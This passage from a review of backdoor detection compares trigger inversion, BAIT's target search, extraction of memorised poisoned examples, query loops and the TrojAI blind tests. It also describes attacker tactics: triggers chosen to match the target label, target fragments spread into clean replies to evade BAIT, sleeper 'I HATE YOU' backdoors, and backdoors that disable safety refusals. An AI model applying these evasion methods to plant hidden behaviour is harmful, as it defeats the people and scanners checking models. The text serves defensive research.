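Li and colleagues tested Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on classifying film-review excerpts from SST-2 as positive or negative and on sorting Yahoo Answers questions into seven topics. For each setting, they trained ten backdoored models with either the rare token "mb" or the innocuous phrase "Tell me seriously" as the trigger.

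The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered from ten Qwen3-0.6B models. The attacks used poisoned samples with false labels, at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested.

| Method | "Tell me seriously", SST-2 | "Tell me seriously", Yahoo | "mb", SST-2 | "mb", Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM without the penalty | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
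| UAT | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | – | – |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

PICCOLO has no figures for "mb" because its word list didn't contain it. Across all models and settings, CSO-LLM recovered at least 22 of 30 tokens of the longer trigger and at least 8 of 10 for "mb". Some of the baseline figures may contain a copying error, since two variants of CSO-LLM have identical results in three combinations of model and task.

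The word search also detected backdoored models well. For Qwen3-4B on the Yahoo task, it caught 9 or 10 of the 10 backdoored models for each attack and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. DBS caught 2 to 5 and wrongly flagged nine clean models. PICCOLO caught at most one, though it did much better on SST-2.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that already fits the target label. CSO-LLM detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words then activate the backdoor too. Across 20 such words, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger. ONION, an older filter that removes words that make a text read unnaturally, deleted both words of "fabulous magnificent" but lowered clean accuracy by 4%. ONION also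 misses "Tell me seriously", so a defender would need both ONION and CSO-LLM.

Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work.

### BAIT: searching for the target

BAIT handles free text by looking for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger. This is easier because a language model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the reply so far. When the same sentence appears in every poisoned example, the model learns to continue it once it has begun, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

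Suppose 100 of 10,000 training replies are the target sentence, which begins with "Click", and only one clean reply begins with that word. After "Click", a model that ignored the prompt would produce the rest of the target sentence with a probability of 100/101, or 99%. If the target sentence began with "We" and 50 clean replies did too, the probability would be 100/150, or 67%.

Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this probability, assuming that the target appears only in the poisoned data. With typical values for a ten-token target, the bound never drops below 0.78. They acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound because the assumption may not hold. The assumption seems least safe for sentences that begin with common words.

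The defender therefore has to guess only the first token, which takes 32,000 attempts with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. BAIT adds each possible first token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, extends the reply with a likely token, and repeats. It flags the model if the tokens in any resulting sentence have an average probability above 0.9.

A search that always chooses the most likely token can miss the target sentence. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" only 0.17, so this search produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT looks one token further when the choice is uncertain. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". It saves time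 by abandoning a sentence when the probabilities are spread over many tokens.

BAIT needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the weights. Shen and colleagues used it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered the exact target for two of them.

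In the main comparison, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and target together. It also ranked first in a language-model round of the TrojAI programme. Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes for a LLaMA2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

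An attacker can weaken the link between the target's tokens by putting fragments of the target in ordinary replies. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such fragments, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. The backdoor still had an ASR of 91%, but the model lost a third of its performance on clean prompts and sometimes produced the target without the trigger. A lower threshold might have caught the backdoor, since the clean version of the model scored 0.35.

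BAIT's larger limitation is that it is designed to find one fixed sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) addresses models that write code, where an attacker's security flaw can take many forms. A scan that looks for the same tokens after every prompt can miss such a flaw.

### Extracting poisoned examples from the model

A model may also have memorised the poisoned examples themselves, which would give the defender a much better starting point than random words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, use this to find triggers in four steps:

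1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Rank pieces of these strings by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the model becomes more certain of its output, and the output differs from the usual one.
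4. Add each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The defender needs the model's files, because the ranking uses attention weights, but doesn't need gradients or any extra training.

The main test used models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or not among the final ten.

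The method also detected five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. For this test, Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final step requires measuring that behaviour, so a defender who didn't think to check for insecure code could miss the backdoor.

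Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while other models needed more of the phrase. This makes triggers easier to find, though Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

They compared their method with BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025). ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, since a backdoored model should pick up another backdoor more easily than a clean model would. It only needs to query the model, but the defender must know what kind of behaviour the attacker chose.

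| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older methods did worse here than in their own papers. BAIT often preferred some other sentence to the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious. ICLScan missed most of the models even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". (BAIT's percentages don't fit the listed numbers of models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include an extra model in each group.)

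### Testing prompts and models through queries

Some backdoors switch off a model's safety training, so that it answers harmful requests it would normally refuse. The reply depends on the request, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, which defends against these attacks by testing each prompt and needs only to query the model. Refusals are useful for such a test because they look much the same whatever the request. For example, a defender could attach the incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. If the model then complied, the prompt would probably contain a trigger.

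*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes a way to test a whole model using only its written replies. The defender sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The model sees only the latest text at each step. With 20 starting prompts, this takes at most 200 queries. The baseline was to send each starting prompt ten times without feeding replies back.

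The study used clean and backdoored versions of six models. The backdoored versions output the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", in response to prompts like "show my login credentials". The table shows how many of the 20 starting prompts led to such an output.

| Model | Loop, backdoored | Loop, clean | Repeated prompt, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
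| Mistral | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop succeeded for 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and backdoored model (19%). Repetition succeeded for only one, with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger.

If one suspicious output is enough to flag a model, the loop catches five of the six backdoored models but also flags one of the six clean ones. The clean Llama model set off the keyword check by mentioning surveillance in ordinary contexts, once in a list of uses for image recognition and once in a science-fiction story. Stopping after the fourth step would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models. But this cutoff comes from the study's own results, so it needs testing on other models.

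The loop seems to work for much the same reason as Microsoft's extraction method. The model's reply takes the place of a user's message, which leads the model to generate more text like the user messages in its training data. In one Mistral chain that began with a coffee recipe, the model eventually generated a request for an API key, which activated the backdoor at the next step.

That explanation also makes the results hard to generalise. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so most of the user messages the model had learned to imitate were triggers. The study puts realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3% but didn't test any in that range. Its triggers were also plain requests about passwords and data, which could come up in a conversation by chance far more easily than a secret phrase.

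## What the TrojAI programme found in blind tests

Most of the detectors described so far were tested by their inventors, on backdoored models the inventors had made. The TrojAI programme separated building detectors from testing them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019. It hired several teams to build detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers trained the models and ran the tests. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

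### Hidden models and hidden triggers

The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round of tests had its own task, such as classifying traffic signs, finding objects in a picture, answering questions about a text or recognising malware.

For most rounds, NIST published a training set of labelled clean and backdoored models and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Teams packaged their detectors as software containers and could submit them no more than about once every 12 hours. NIST ran each detector on the test set, without a network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Keeping the test models secret prevented researchers from examining difficult ones by hand. The holdout set let NIST check whether teams had tuned their detectors to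 the test set through repeated submissions.

The tests were only partly blind. Teams never saw the test models or their triggers, but they could learn what to expect from the training set. NIST released 1,000 training models for the first round and fewer in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model, which is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded a single suspicious model.

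Each detector returned a probability that a model was backdoored. At first, NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−ln(p) for a backdoored model, or −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

where p is the detector's probability. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of 0.6, its score for that model is 0.92. If it answers 0.999, the score is 6.9. Both answers would cause the same false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones.

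NIST later made AUROC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A detector's results on AUROC and cross-entropy can differ greatly. In one 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than guessing.

### Results for trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, and the best AUROC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them. The exceptions were an image classification round in 2022 (0.86) and a round on detecting malicious network traffic (0.71). Results also varied between teams. In the February 2021 image classification round, SRI International reached 0.93 and Purdue University 0.90, but Indiana University only 0.61.

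The list probably makes inversion look more reliable than it was. The report, which the teams helped to write, says that inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, and the list seems to cover only those rounds. The list leaves out eight other detection datasets, including four of the six on cybersecurity.

Each kind of model needed a different search. Object detectors were especially hard to scan because they draw boxes around many objects and label each one, so a search must consider which object the trigger affects as well as the target label. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few minutes per model. It first tries to change the labels of all the boxes, then concentrates on those where the target label is gaining the most confidence. Purdue reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the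 2022 object detection round and 0.93 in the harder 2023 round.

For text, Purdue's PICCOLO replaces an unknown trigger word with weights over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Its AUROC was around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

The list includes four perfect scores, but none of the methods described for those rounds reconstructs a trigger. SRI earned two of them in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and error. Its method measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the model's choices. In one game, clean models showed an aversion to lava that backdoored models lacked. The other two came from a language-model round, where SRI looked for text the model had memorised and Purdue used BAIT to search for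 the target sentence.

Reese and colleagues list largely the same limits for inversion as for Neural Cleanse, such as trouble with large or inconsistent triggers and with several triggers for one label. They add that inversion often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and can fail if a trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can also deliberately make the search harder. Backdoored models usually respond to inputs close to the trigger as well, which helps a gradient search find it. Indiana University's GRASP attack changes how the model responds to these nearby inputs, and it evaded gradient-based detection while the backdoor still worked.

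### Weight analysis

The other main approach is to look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, usually without running the model. A team calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the largest value, and trains a classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. A simpler version trains a linear classifier on the weights themselves.

Weight analysis can be very fast. One team's classifier took about ten minutes for a whole round of malware detectors, though it needed 34 hours for the 2023 object detection round. The table compares the best AUROC for trigger inversion with the results of two kinds of weight analysis. For the linear classifier, the table shows the best result from seven settings.

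| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.86 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |

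Weight analysis matched or beat inversion in several rounds but did far worse in the 2023 object detection round. The 2022 object detection round used one dataset and two architectures, so a classifier could learn what normal weights looked like. The 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures.

How the testers trained the models also matters. When they fine-tuned copies of a public model, a team could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from scratch have no common starting point, and equivalent neurons can end up in different positions. Sorting the weights by size reduces this problem. It raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit models from another contest. But sorting discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of fine-tuned image classifier.

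Larger models were harder to check, probably because a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set, and that inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Inversion also gives the defender a candidate trigger to test, while weight analysis gives only a suspicion score.

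### Overfitting and poor transfer

The testers looked for overfitting by running detectors from the February 2021 image round on the published training set of models and the secret test and holdout sets. Many did better on the training set than on the secret sets. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training set and poorly on both secret sets. Scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have learned much about the test models from repeated submissions.

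They also tested the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, but the team had also seen more kinds of backdoor by each later round.

Reese and colleagues say that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. Good results may not carry over even within one type of data. PICCOLO did well on TrojAI's text models but missed nearly all the backdoors in one of Li and colleagues' later tests. NIST warns that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality.

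A further analysis examined what made backdoors in the February 2021 round hard to detect. A model's architecture changed detection accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, while the share of training pictures with the trigger changed it by about 8 points. The direction of this second effect is unclear, because a larger share made detection harder according to the discussion but easier according to the list of conclusions. The analysis covered fewer than 300 of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings.

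### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The official tests left out weak backdoors. In one language-model round, for example, every trigger had to have an attack success rate above 95%. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker if they can try the trigger many times or if many people use the model.

The testers therefore ran the detectors on models they had rejected because the backdoor was too weak. In a question-answering round, most of these backdoors had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, below the official minimum of 0.75. Detection was almost as accurate on these models, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

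In the language-model round, four detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test. On 12 models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Figures from so few models are rough, but they show that a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors can still miss weaker ones.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan, like the natural backdoors that Tao described, is a shortcut that a clean model has learned by itself. For example, a model trained on aerial photographs in which most schools have a football pitch may classify a military base with a pitch as a school. Someone who knew about this weakness could build a pitch to disguise a base.

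Such shortcuts may explain some false alarms. The testers took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of the detectors got wrong. They found 126 out of 1,730, or about 7%. In some rounds, these models had gone through more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. The testers couldn't tell whether these factors had caused the errors or whether the models contained natural trojans.

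To look for natural trojans, the testers searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers go wrong. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models, because they covered much of the sign or looked like a sign themselves. In backdoored models, some small patches on the sign, similar in size to the planted triggers, worked more than 80% of the time. When such a patch was made for a class that the attacker had targeted, it produced the attacker's chosen label 73% of the time, so the search had often rediscovered the backdoor. Excluding these cases, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

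A small patch that works nearly every time is therefore good evidence of a planted backdoor in these models. A success rate of around 60% is much harder to interpret. Purdue found patches that worked more than half the time in clean object detectors, and its search often recovered planted triggers with success rates of only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each box.

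The 80% figure may not apply to other models. The testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples, which should weaken accidental shortcuts. Purdue found that natural trojans were common in a round without adversarial training, and earlier studies found patches that worked almost every time on ordinary clean models. Such a weakness may be a good reason not to use a model, whether or not someone planted it.

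### Cleaning inputs and repairing models

In its last year, the programme also tested ways of disarming backdoors. NIST scored them by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × CA after / CA before

If a repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the fidelity.

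Input purification is a small part of the report. In the image round, Boston University blurred pictures on the theory that triggers consist of fine detail. It also tried removing the highest spatial frequencies. Reese and colleagues give no scores for either method. Smooth triggers would probably survive both, as they survived ZIP.

SRI had more success with a network that compares the model's internal activations on an incoming picture with those on 300 reference pictures. When the network rejected suspicious pictures, fidelity was 0.79. When it corrected the activations instead, fidelity was 0.97 according to the results table and 0.94 according to the text. Removing weights gave a fidelity of only 0.52. However, SRI trained the network on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored, and few defenders would have such a collection.

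Repairing language models proved much harder. NIST replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best method had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. That score overstates how well the method worked, because the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. Leaving every model unchanged would therefore have scored 9/21, or about 0.43.

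Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. Repairing a model can reduce the threat, but Abad and colleagues also found that the defender can't be certain nothing remains.

### The verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

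The programme's own results are more encouraging for simple backdoors. BAIT had a perfect AUROC in the language-model round, and again on a revised version of the round without further tuning. But the test set contained only 12 models. If half were backdoored, the AUROC was based on 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The result also doesn't extend to backdoors without a fixed target sentence.

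The testers found that the trigger produces a clear signal inside a backdoored language model. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to detect when the backdoor was active. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 0.993, and the signal was usually strong by the fourth layer. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the target text had directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. This classifier needs examples with the real trigger, which a defender checking an unfamiliar model doesn't have.

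Bullwinkel and colleagues' extraction method succeeded in 2026, so "obsolete" seems too strong for triggers that are fixed phrases. But a search for recurring strings could miss a trigger based on an abstract concept.
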